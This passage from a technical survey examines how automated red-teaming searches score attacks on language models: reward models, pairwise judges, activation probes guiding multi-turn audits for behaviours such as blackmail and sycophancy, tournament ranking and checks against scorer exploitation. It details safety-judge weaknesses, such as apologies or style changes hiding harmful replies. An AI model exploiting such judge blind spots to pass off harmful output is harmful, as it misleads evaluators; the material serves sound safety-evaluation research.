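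Liu, Kemik and colleagues then looked for cases in which Opus was wrong. They picked out 274 responses that Opus had counted as violations although its written reasons pointed to some other fault. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 by hand and found that none had achieved the attack's objective. A perfect copy of Opus would have rewarded all of them. Jev, a commercial scoring model that had not been trained on these labels, rejected 223. The researchers did not run the trained Laya on this set, so it is unknown how many of these errors it inherited. Because they searched for such mistakes deliberately, the 274 cases cannot be used to estimate how often Opus makes them.

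Other work has found biases that a reward model could easily learn. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that prompted judges overrate responses that agree to help but provide no content. A search guided by a reward model with this bias would collect such responses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of responses could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses that a safety judge missed.

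Judges that compare responses can be even more sensitive to tone. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) describes tests of eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,303 pairs of responses that people had also compared for safety. An apology at the start of a response shifted the judges' preferences by up to 98%, according to a summary in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Since many refusals begin with an apology, a reward model trained on such verdicts could learn to treat apologies as a sign of harmlessness and give a response that apologises and then complies a low score.

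Using several judges to label the data removes only the errors they don't share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four safety judges with human labels. Three of the four were each less accurate on responses that the other three had all misjudged, with accuracy falling from 51–59% to 17–30%. A mixture of Mistral and Llama Guard labels, like Ferret's, may well contain such shared errors.

Better labels are affordable because a team buys them only once. At the prices and lengths assumed earlier, having Claude Opus 4.6 compare 24,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $264, compared with $704 to judge a single run of 32,000 candidates four times each. The *RedTWIZ* team trained on labels from people and from static analysis, which checks code without running it, instead of labels from a language-model judge. This approach needs enough successful attacks. Only 181 of the team's 1,605 explanation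 examples were malicious, too few to train on, so the team went back to a prompted 70B model for explanations.

### Scoring a new target

Reuse saves the most when one reward model serves many targets, but each new target's responses differ in style from those in the training data. Pala and colleagues ran Ferret with a reward model against three more targets, and it was faster than the filtered baseline on all three. It took 234 minutes instead of 418 to reach 85% on Llama 2-chat 13B, 78 instead of 110 to reach 90% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 36 instead of 44 to reach 90% on Mistral 7B. They describe only one training set, so the reward model was probably the same each time. But these rates come from Llama Guard, and there are no GPT-4 figures for the three targets.

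The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are further evidence that automated safety judges can be unreliable. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods and collected 6,642 responses that a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them as harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The classifier from HarmBench was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and on up to 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

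A different threshold would not have helped. For JailJudge, another of the four, the researchers directly measured the ranking ability a search needs, which is how often a harmful response gets a higher score than a harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B, this happened between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

These figures understate how well the judges do in general, because the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge classifies correctly and keeps the cases that a similar model had already misjudged. But the elites in an archive are also responses that a scorer rated highly, so late in a search the scorer rates much the same kind of material.

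The responses a search produces can also change as it runs. A reward model built from the early part of a run is trained mostly on refusals and weak attacks, and later it has to rank responses more harmful than any in its training data. Its scores have no fixed maximum, so they needn't saturate as a probability does, but they may still rank those responses in the wrong order.

Before reusing a reward model on a new target, a team can check its accuracy by having people or a stronger judge compare a few hundred pairs of the target's responses. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points. If accuracy has dropped, the team can retrain the model on more pairs from the new target. Retraining shifts the scale of the model's scores, so the search has to rescore its stored elites, which number 110 in Ferret's archive.

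## Reading a score from the target model's activations

A reward model has to process each response after the target has written it. A linear probe skips that step by using the target's activations, which are the numbers the target already computed at every layer to represent each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained a probe with 3,584 weights on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model, so computing a score takes almost no computation.

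Researchers first used probes to study what information a model's activations contain, and later turned them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. Most of these monitors detect something that is already in the conversation. Jao and Lampinen instead train probes to predict how a test conversation will develop, and use the predictions to choose which branches to continue. (*AERIC* (2026) describes a similar forecast of unsafe replies, but uses it for monitoring rather than to guide a search.) Their probes replace a judge that forecasts the outcome of each branch separately, so the study doesn't test pairwise comparison. But any judge model, pairwise or not, uses a lot of compute if it runs at every step of a search.

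### Crediting the turns that lead up to a failure

Jao and Lampinen train their probes on past audits, where they can see how each conversation ended, because a conversation can be heading towards a failure before the target has done anything wrong. A search that scored only what has happened so far would give such a conversation the same score as one that is unlikely to lead to a failure.

A judge model gives every turn $t$ a score $r_t$ from 0 to 1 for how strongly the target's replies show the behaviour under test. The value of the last turn is its own score. Working backwards from there, the value of each earlier turn is

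$$V_t = r_t + 0.9\,V_{t+1}.$$

Suppose a three-turn conversation has judge scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Turn | Judge score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.01 | 0.909 |

Turn 1 scores 0 but has a value of 0.909, because it led to the behaviour two turns later. If the target had refused throughout, the value of turn 1 would be 0. The factor of 0.9, called the discount, reduces the credit for later scores, so a score of 1 ten turns later adds only 0.35.

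Some turns in the training data have more than one continuation. Suppose a turn scores 0.1 and its two continuations have values of 0.2 and 0.8. The Expected Value Probe's training target uses the average of the two values, giving 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, while the Max Value Probe's uses the higher value, giving 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

The probe's input, $h_t$, is the average of the target's activations at one layer over all the tokens of a turn, including both the auditor's message and the target's reply. The prediction is

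$$\hat V_t = w^\top h_t,$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ that minimise the squared difference between $\hat V_t$ and $V_t$. The target itself doesn't change. Each behaviour needs its own probe.

These values don't quite match the goal of the search, because they add up scores over many turns, whereas the result of an audit is the highest single score. Over 12 turns, a conversation that scores 0.5 every time has a first-turn value of about 3.6. One that scores 0 until the last turn, then the maximum of 1, has a first-turn value of 0.31, although it contains the more serious failure. Training on the highest later score instead of the sum would fit the goal better.

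### What the probe saves

Jao and Lampinen tested 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare, on the versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They ran five search methods ten times for each behaviour and model, which makes 2,700 audits. Four of the methods use the branching search described earlier, which runs for 12 turns and draws 96 replies from the target. The probe replaces the 288 calls to Claude Opus 4.8 otherwise needed to rank those replies, and adds no other model calls.

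The audit still needs a judge after the search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each of the 96 replies once, and the highest score is the audit's result. The probe reduces the total number of judge calls from 384 to 96, or by 75%.

The experiment does not test a simpler method, in which Sonnet scores each reply during the search instead of afterwards and the search ranks branches by those scores. This would require no extra calls and no probe. But Sonnet would then both steer the search and measure its result, leaving no held-out evaluator, and scores for the conversation so far may be worse than forecasts for choosing branches.

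Extracting activations slows the target down a little, but this delay is small compared with making 288 calls to Opus. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with far less compute, but the comparison assumes that obtaining the activations takes no extra compute. In one test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the extraction tool *vLLM-Lens* made generation about 20% slower. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tool slowed batch jobs by 0.4% to 6.8%.

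The probe needs to be trained only once, on judge scores. A team that has already run audits with this kind of final scoring has the scores it needs. If the team has to run new audits, three of the same size use as many judge calls as the probe saves in one later audit, plus the calls to the target and the auditor.

### The probe, the judge and random choice

The table gives the average result over the 18 behaviours.

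| Search method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, the standard audit | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Branching search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Branching search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Branching search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Branching search, Opus judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

On average, both probes came within 0.05 of the Opus judge at every model size. A difference of 0.05 is large here, because the judge itself beat random choice by only 0.04 to 0.11. On the 27B model, the judge's lead was 0.04 with a margin of error of 0.07, so it may have been no better than random choice, and matching it would then be weak evidence for the probes. Stronger evidence is that both probes beat random choice by more than the margin of error at every size.

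The probes may also have had an advantage over Opus because they were trained on judge scores similar to those that decide the result, and Opus was not. If Sonnet supplied both sets of scores, the probes could have learned its particular preferences.

The random-choice row separates the effect of the scorer from the effect of the search, so it is useful beyond this study. Petri is a serious baseline, and Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, Petri's auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor's context but not in the target's.

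With the same number of tokens, the probe-guided searches beat Petri by 0.22 to 0.34, and the branching search alone accounted for roughly two-thirds of that gain. Comparing only Petri with the probe-guided search could therefore have made the probe's effect look about three times as large as it was. Ferret's comparison with Rainbow Teaming has this weakness because it changed the scorer and the number of candidates at the same time.

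"Random" here means random choice among messages that a capable auditor wrote, so the candidates were already good. The measure may also favour branching because it takes the highest of many scores. A search that draws more varied replies has more chances of a high score, including one the judge gave by mistake.

Older evidence also suggests that search structure matters. In *Tree of Attacks* (2023), a search over single prompts succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 84% of the time. The rate fell to 48% without branching and to 72% without a filter that removed off-topic prompts. Removing the filter also more than doubled the number of queries. Neither test isolates the effect of ranking candidates by score.

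In other fields, the scorer can matter much more. *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a proof search that solved 25 of 30 problems with its normal scoring and 7 with random scores. All 7 had small search trees, which suggests that good scores matter most when a solution takes many steps. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a trained value model beat random selection. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a probe to choose between branches of a model's reasoning, but the branches so rarely led to different outcomes that a comparison with random choice couldn't show whether the probe helped.

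A scorer could matter more in an archive, where selection is stronger. As a rough estimate, if quality is normally distributed and the scorer ranks perfectly, keeping the best four of eight candidates, as this search does at each turn, raises average quality by about 0.7 standard deviations. Keeping the best of the 320 candidates that may compete for a Rainbow Teaming cell raises it by about 2.9.

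### Training on a weaker model's conversations

A well-behaved target rarely gives replies that score high, and a probe needs such examples to learn from. Jao and Lampinen therefore reuse the judged conversations from their audits of Gemma 3 4B. They run the text of each conversation through a larger model, record that model's activations, and train a new probe on them to predict values derived from the original scores. The 4B model's probe can't be reused because the two models' lists of activations differ in length. The larger model doesn't have to write any replies, and the judge doesn't have to score anything new.

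On the 12B and 27B models, probes trained this way did as well as probes trained on the larger model's own conversations, with average differences of at most 0.011. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, both kinds of probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice, and each beat random choice on 15 of the 18 behaviours. Opus gave the final scores in that experiment, so a fit to Sonnet's preferences is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Jao and Lampinen did not run a judge-guided search on Gemma 4 for comparison, and they did not test transfer between model families.

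When a new model has the same architecture as the old one, even the probe's weights may carry over. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from each. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, but they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A value probe averages over the auditor's messages as well as the replies, so it could, like Llama Guard, give high scores to alarming messages that the target handled well.

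Probes may need less training data when the target model is larger. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. A probe needed about 8,200 labelled examples to get halfway from chance to its best performance on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. However, their examples were carefully matched pairs, and forecasting a conversation is probably harder.

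### Shortcuts and access

Some of Jao and Lampinen's early probes, simple detectors trained on pairs of conversations in which only one showed the behaviour, learned the wrong thing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on two kinds of pairs scored 0.94 on their own test data but averaged only 0.51 and 0.43 on pairs produced in other ways. One had apparently learned to detect the writing style of the model that wrote the contrasting replies, and the other the length of those replies. Training on all four kinds of pairs in equal parts raised the average to 0.72. A high score on test data from the same source is therefore weak evidence that a probe works. A useful check is to train a second probe on the opening scenario alone, before the target has replied. If this probe can predict the judge's scores, the main probe may be detecting the scenario instead of the behaviour.

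*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that harm is harder to read from activations in the early turns of a conversation than in late ones. A search may therefore discard promising branches early, when the probe is least reliable. The paper also found that what a probe learns from one style of attack carries over unevenly to others, so a team that changes its auditor may have to retrain its probes.

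Probes also require access to the target's activations, which rules out models available only through an API. Developers can use them on their own models, and outsiders can use them on models with downloadable weights. Model size is no longer much of an obstacle, since *vLLM-Lens* runs on models with up to a trillion parameters. But access to activations doesn't guarantee a better audit. *AuditBench* (2026) tested tools for agents that audit models with hidden behaviours, and the tools that used activations did worse than the best tools that used only text.

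A search over single prompts, such as Rainbow Teaming, has no later turns to forecast. The value of a response is therefore its judge score, and the probe is a faster way to estimate that score. An archive with ten risk categories would need up to ten probes, and each new target model would need its own set unless the old weights also worked on it.

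## Keeping comparisons but making fewer of them

A team may want to keep a pairwise judge because it can separate responses that the same model would score equally if it rated them individually. GPT-5 often gave equal scores in Landesberg's tests. The team can still save compute by making fewer comparisons. Most methods for doing this come from sports tournaments, search engines and general text evaluation, and few have any results from red-teaming.

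### Five candidates and an elite

Suppose a search generates five candidates for one cell, as Ferret does, and has to find the most harmful response among those from the five candidates and the elite. Comparing every pair of the six responses takes 15 comparisons, while a knockout takes five because each comparison eliminates one response. If each comparison uses four calls to offset position bias, comparing every pair takes 60 calls and a knockout takes 20. Scoring the responses individually takes five calls, because the search has already stored the elite's score.

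The judge version described in *FERRET* compares each of the five candidates with the elite, then runs a knockout among the winners. The first step takes five comparisons and the second takes up to four, for a total of five to nine. Running a knockout among all five candidates first, then comparing the winner with the elite, always takes five comparisons and gives the same result if the judge is transitive. Ferret's order also takes five when at most one candidate beats the elite, which is probably common late in a run, and its first five comparisons can run in parallel.

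A judge can instead read all six responses at once and pick the most harmful. *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this method, called setwise prompting, for ranking documents. It reduces the number of calls by replacing the pairwise comparisons inside a sorting algorithm with choices from small sets (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2025). The table uses the same lengths as before (300 tokens of instructions and 400 per response) and assumes that a setwise judge sees the six responses in four different orders.

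| Method | Comparisons | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15 | 60 | 66,000 |
| Ferret's judge version | 5 to 9 | 20 to 36 | 22,000 to 39,600 |
| Knockout | 5 | 20 | 22,000 |
| Setwise choice, four orders | – | 4 | 10,800 |
| Scoring | – | 5 | 3,500 |

A model can choose better when it scores each option separately than when it reads them all together. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to choose actions for agents. On one benchmark, it chose correctly 62.6% of the time when it scored options separately and at most 41.6% when it read them together, partly because the answer labels were sensitive to position. Reading them together was better for choosing tools and functions, but by less than three percentage points.

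Li and colleagues also show when a model has to see the other options. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but if 1 replaces 8, the median is 2. No fixed scores for 2 and 5 can pick out the median in both sets. Harmfulness is different because whether one response is more harmful than another doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. The other responses may still be useful to a judge as points of reference.

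Making fewer comparisons also makes each judging error matter more. In a knockout among six responses, the best one has to win two or three matches in a row. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best response has a 64% chance of winning the knockout when it needs two wins and a 51% chance when it needs three. Comparing every pair gives each response five results, so one wrong verdict doesn't necessarily change the winner.

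A knockout can produce scores as well as a winner. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) had the judge grade both answers in each match, then averaged each answer's grades at the end. In tests on exam answers and translations, the average correlation with expert grades across three Llama judges was 0.475, compared with 0.405 when the judges graded answers separately. But for the 70B judge on translations, the correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268, perhaps because the judge could already grade a single translation well and the second one only interfered with its grading.

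### Turning wins into scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which reward-model training uses to fit a neural network, can also score each response directly, giving the search graded scores that it can store. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. If response A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C in three out of four, the best-fitting scores put A ahead of B by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and B ahead of C by the same amount. A is then 2.2 ahead of C, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even though the judge never compared them.

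As with a reward model trained within cells, scores from different cells aren't comparable. Comparing each new elite with one or two reference responses shared by all cells would make them comparable. If people labelled the references, the scores would also give some indication of which attacks had worked.

Elo, the rating system used in chess, is a running version of the same model. It updates the two ratings after each match instead of refitting all the scores:

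$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\left(\text{result} - \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}\right).$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the fraction is the expected result. With $K = 32$, a response that beats an equally rated one gains 16 points, and one that beats an opponent rated 400 points lower gains about 3. The ratings depend on the order of the matches. Refitting a Bradley–Terry model avoids this and takes very little computation compared with a judge call, so Elo has little advantage here.

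Scores can be fitted well without comparing every pair. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) tested this on SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each article. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 comparisons. With Llama 2 13B as the judge, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.393 with human ratings. They then computed scores in three ways from a random 48 of the 240 comparisons.

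| Scores computed from 48 comparisons | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 0.308 |
| Bradley–Terry, wins and losses | 0.331 |
| Bradley–Terry, the judge's probabilities | 0.377 |

The last method replaces each win or loss with the probability the judge gave to its verdict, so a 95% preference counts more than a 55% one. It requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

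On larger sets of several hundred to a thousand texts, about ten comparisons per text were nearly enough. Going from five per text to fifty raised the correlation by only 0.008 on average. With a fixed number of comparisons per text, the total grows in proportion to the number of texts instead of its square, which would also remove the quadratic term from Dang and colleagues' theorem.

The saving depends on how many prompts are in the cell. RainbowPlus stored about 80 prompts per cell in one run. Comparing every pair of 80 prompts takes 3,160 comparisons, while ten per prompt takes 800. With 20 prompts, there are 190 pairs, so making ten comparisons per prompt, or 200 in total, saves nothing. With six responses and one place to fill, a knockout tournament is enough. The judges in this study date from 2022 and 2023, and none of the texts were responses to attacks.

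### Which pairs to compare

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a verdict gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for two equal responses but only 0.045 for a gap of 3, where the stronger response wins 95% of the time, because the result was already predictable from the scores. One of Liusie and colleagues' selection rules multiplies this quantity by the current uncertainty about the gap, so it favours closely scored pairs that the judge has seldom compared.

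However, mistakes about close pairs do the least damage. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six small judges ranked 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that people rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well.

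Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.25 for close pairs. A team that measures a judge's flip rate should therefore report the rate for distant pairs separately, because even a moderate rate there is a warning sign of inaccurate rankings, while a high rate on close pairs may be harmless.

Comparing two closely matched responses gives the most information about which is better, but the answer matters little if either would make a good elite. A search with a small budget can leave such ties unresolved and use its judge calls on candidates whose quality is less certain. It can't ignore small differences altogether, because hundreds of small improvements can add up to a much stronger attack.

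Search engines face a similar problem when they look for the ten best documents out of 100. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños et al., 2025) counts the model calls that different sorting algorithms need for this. Heapsort needed the fewest when each call made one comparison. Quicksort compares many items with one pivot, and these comparisons can run together in a batch. With two comparisons per batch, quicksort needed about 44% fewer calls than heapsort. The paper counts a batch as one call, so this saves time rather than tokens. Ferret's first stage works the same way, with the elite as the pivot.

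Sorting also uses calls to rank items that have no chance of winning. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared sorting with an adaptive tournament that concentrates on likely winners. The judge was Flan-T5-XL, a small, older model. The scores below measure ranking quality from 0 to 100.

| Calls | Best sorting algorithm | Adaptive tournament |
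|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.9 | 30.1 |
| 300 | 56.4 | 66.1 |
| 500 | 68.2 | 67.0 |

The tournament was still in its early stages at 100 calls, and 500 calls were enough for a thorough sort. Both methods used two calls per pair, one in each order. When Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues used one call per pair, in a random order, the tournament reached 68.0 after 250 calls.

Randomizing the order of the two texts turns position bias into noise, which averages out when each document is compared many times. In Rainbow Teaming, one comparison decides whether an elite survives, so the noise can't average out. Liusie and colleagues' correction suits that case better. They measured the average probability that a judge gives to the first text, which was 0.78 for Llama 2 7B, and used that value as the neutral point instead of 0.5. With this kind of correction, judging each pair in one order worked about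 as well as judging it in both.

Extra comparisons don't remove a bias that the scoring model doesn't include. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the best few items in a pool. Without a term for the judge's biases, the ranking settled on the wrong items however many comparisons it used. Once that term was included, the most efficient approach was to compare items near the edge of the top group. *PARWiS* (2026) describes a method for finding a single winner. It makes an initial ranking of $k$ items from $k-1$ comparisons, then chooses the pairs that would change the ranking most. With six responses, it would start with five comparisons, the same number as a full knockout.

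Swiss-system tournaments, common in chess, pair players who have similar results so far. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapted the idea to add a new language model to a ranked list. Their method compares the new model with one near the middle, then moves up or down the list depending on the result, so a list of $M$ models takes about $\log_2 M$ comparisons. A cell with 80 ranked prompts would take seven. But each comparison in their study averaged verdicts over a whole set of test prompts. A comparison between two attack responses rests on only a few votes, so one early error could send a candidate to the wrong half of the list.

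### Preferences that run in a circle

A knockout doesn't compare the winner with every other response. It assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, which fails if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that chose at random would produce such a cycle in 25% of sets of three responses.

Xu and colleagues measured violations for two OpenAI models on chat answers. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, measured them for four models on summaries, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates for three models on long answers to questions.

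| Judge | Material | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | chat answers | 4–8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat answers | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o mini and three open-weight models | summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| GPT-4o | long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | long answers | 15.3% |

The studies differ in their material and in how they treat ties, so small differences between rows mean little. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier work found more violations with weaker judges, and *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) adds that violations are more common on complex and subjective tasks. Judging harm is often subjective, but none of these rates were measured on harmful responses.

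Even a low rate of cyclic triples affects many decisions. Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. Each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so if 1% of triples were cyclic and cycles occurred independently, 43% of documents would contain a cycle. Each of Ferret's decisions involves six responses, which form 20 triples. Under the same assumption, a 2% rate would produce a cycle in about a third of those decisions.

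Most violations of transitivity involve responses of similar quality. GPT-4 Turbo's violation rate was 4% when the three chatbots that wrote the answers were far apart in ability and 8% when they were close. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie if the two orders gave different verdicts, and found no complete cycles. In the usual violation, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This is reasonable if two small differences add up to a noticeable one. *TrustJudge* (2025) also traces most violations to ties. Rainbow Teaming's judge must name a winner on every call, so some of these ties could turn into cycles.

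Position bias is a second cause. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of in one random order, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even where the order did not affect the verdicts, probably because the judge weighed different qualities in different pairs.

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a knockout between the three, the response that sits out the first match always wins, so the draw decides the result. For example, if A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. A sorting algorithm has the same weakness because it infers some results from others, so its output depends on the starting order when the preferences form a cycle.

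In an archive that keeps only the latest winner, a cycle can let a rewording of a former elite retake its cell. A search could instead keep the last three elites and admit a candidate only if it beats at least two of them, which takes up to three comparisons instead of one. Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference response also avoids the problem, but the result then depends on which reference is used. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each one in turn as the reference, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking.

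Xu and colleagues compared all pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gave a ranking closer to the human one than comparing against a fixed reference did. The correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.81 to 0.85, or from 0.95 to 0.96 after a correction for answer length. Gupta and Kumar tried to remove cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this didn't consistently improve agreement with people. Most cycles involve near equals, so they probably make the attacks a search finds only slightly less harmful.

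### A cheap score first, a judge for near ties

A classifier can settle the clear cases and leave only near ties to the judge. In the earlier estimate, four comparisons by a 70B judge took 440 times as much computation as one score from a 1B classifier. If the search scores every candidate and sends 20% of decisions to the judge, the average per decision is

$$1 + 0.2 \times 440 = 89,$$

a saving of about 80%. For a full Rainbow Teaming run, the judge calls would fall from 8,000 to 1,600. With 2,000 small classifier calls added, the total would go from 14,000 to 9,600. The judge still accounts for nearly all the scoring computation, so the share of decisions it receives matters far more than the cost of the classifier.

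The share of candidates sent to the judge will rise above 20% as the classifier's scores approach 1, because more candidates will look tied with the elite. Measuring the gap in log-odds delays this. A candidate that exploits the classifier is a more serious problem, because it scores clearly higher than the elite and never reaches the judge. It would be safer to let the classifier reject clear losers but have the judge confirm every replacement. This still avoids many judge calls when most candidates lose, although the search will miss good attacks that the classifier underrates.

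Ferret's combined scorer uses the reverse order, with the judge first and Llama Guard 2 second. It still needs at least five of the nine comparisons, and it leaves the finest distinctions to the classifier, which is likely to be worst at them. Its mixed results are therefore weak evidence about a scheme that scores first and sends only near ties to the judge.

A search can also use fewer votes per comparison. The method in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) asks the judge once in each order and accepts the result only if the two verdicts agree. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, but an archive could keep the elite instead. A search that uses four votes can stop after the first two if they agree, because the other two could at most produce a tie. With a flip rate of 17%, like the median that Norman and colleagues found on difficult answers, stopping early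 takes an average of 2.3 calls instead of four.

*BOSS* (2026) describes a system for choosing between answers to reasoning problems with a fixed token budget. After generating the answers, the system uses the remaining tokens to compare those that could still win. If too few tokens remain for even one comparison, it picks the most common answer. A red-teaming search could set a similar limit per iteration and fall back on the classifier's score.

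Some methods come with a statistical guarantee. Gupta and Kumar used conformal prediction, which turns a judge's grade into a range that contains the human grade with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method measures the gap between the judge's grade and the human grade on labelled examples. It then finds a margin that covers about 90% of those gaps and applies it to each new grade. With a margin of 1, a grade of 3 becomes the range 2 to 4. Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting grades with narrow ranges and sending a response to a person if the range covers the whole scale.

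The guarantee held in all their tests, but it doesn't identify near ties. Each combination of judge and criterion has a single margin, so the width of a range depends only on the grade. A grade of 5 becomes 4 to 5, which is narrower than the range around a 3 only because the scale ends at 5. Late in a search, when most elites have top grades, the ranges would be narrowest, suggesting the most certainty, even though the grades no longer separated the elites. The guarantee also holds only on average, over responses like the labelled ones, and a search keeps producing new kinds.

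To test the classifier's decisions more directly, a team can choose the score gap above which the classifier decides alone, then have people or a strong judge check a fresh random sample of those decisions. If all 59 decisions in a sample of 59 are right, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. The team should repeat the check during the run, because the candidates change.

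### Tuning the judge itself

The remaining comparisons can also cost less. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, searched 4,480 judge configurations, combining seven open-weight models, four temperatures, 80 prompts, and the choice of showing each pair of answers in one order or both. They tested every configuration on 400 pairs of chat answers with known human preferences, then the best 1,200 on 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 on 3,548 pairs. The search cost about $2,000, compared with an estimated $2 million for standard methods. The fraction in the title refers to this difference in search cost, not to the cost of running the judge.

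| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 42% | – |
| Tuned, under 10B parameters | 45% | $0.21 |
| Tuned, under 32B | 47% | $0.48 |
| Tuned, under 72B | 49% | $0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini with the Arena-Hard prompt | 50% | $1.20 |

Ties count as a third outcome, so random guessing would agree 33% of the time. The largest tuned judge nearly matched GPT-4o mini at 40% of the price. The smallest was only three points better than choosing the longer answer.

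The choice of model affected agreement most, followed closely by the output format. In the best format, the judge scored each of the two answers from 0 to 10 instead of only naming a winner. Judging the answers in both orders increased agreement. Higher temperatures reduced it, as did asking for an explanation first, so leaving out the explanation saves output tokens without hurting agreement. An example in the prompt helped large models but made small ones less reliable.

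These settings may not be the best for judging harm, since people choosing between chat answers reward different qualities. A team can check this without repeating the whole search for settings. Five output formats, with or without an explanation and in one or both orders, make 20 configurations. Testing each on 400 pairs from the team's own search takes 8,000 judgments, or about $4 at $0.48 per 1,000. Most of the expense would be paying people to label the 400 pairs.

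## Checking that the search has not learned to please its scorer

Even when a scorer raises far fewer false alarms than the *RedTWIZ* classifiers did, they can outnumber the real successes. Suppose a search generates 1,000 candidates, of which 2% truly succeed, and the scorer accepts 90% of the successes (18 of 20) and 5% of the failures (49 of 980). It judges 95% of the candidates correctly, but only 27% of the attacks it accepts are real successes.

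That share falls as targets become more robust, because real successes get rarer while the number of failures to misjudge hardly changes.

| True successes per 1,000 candidates | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Accepted attacks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 3% |

With this scorer, about 5% of candidates would appear to succeed even against a target that never complied.

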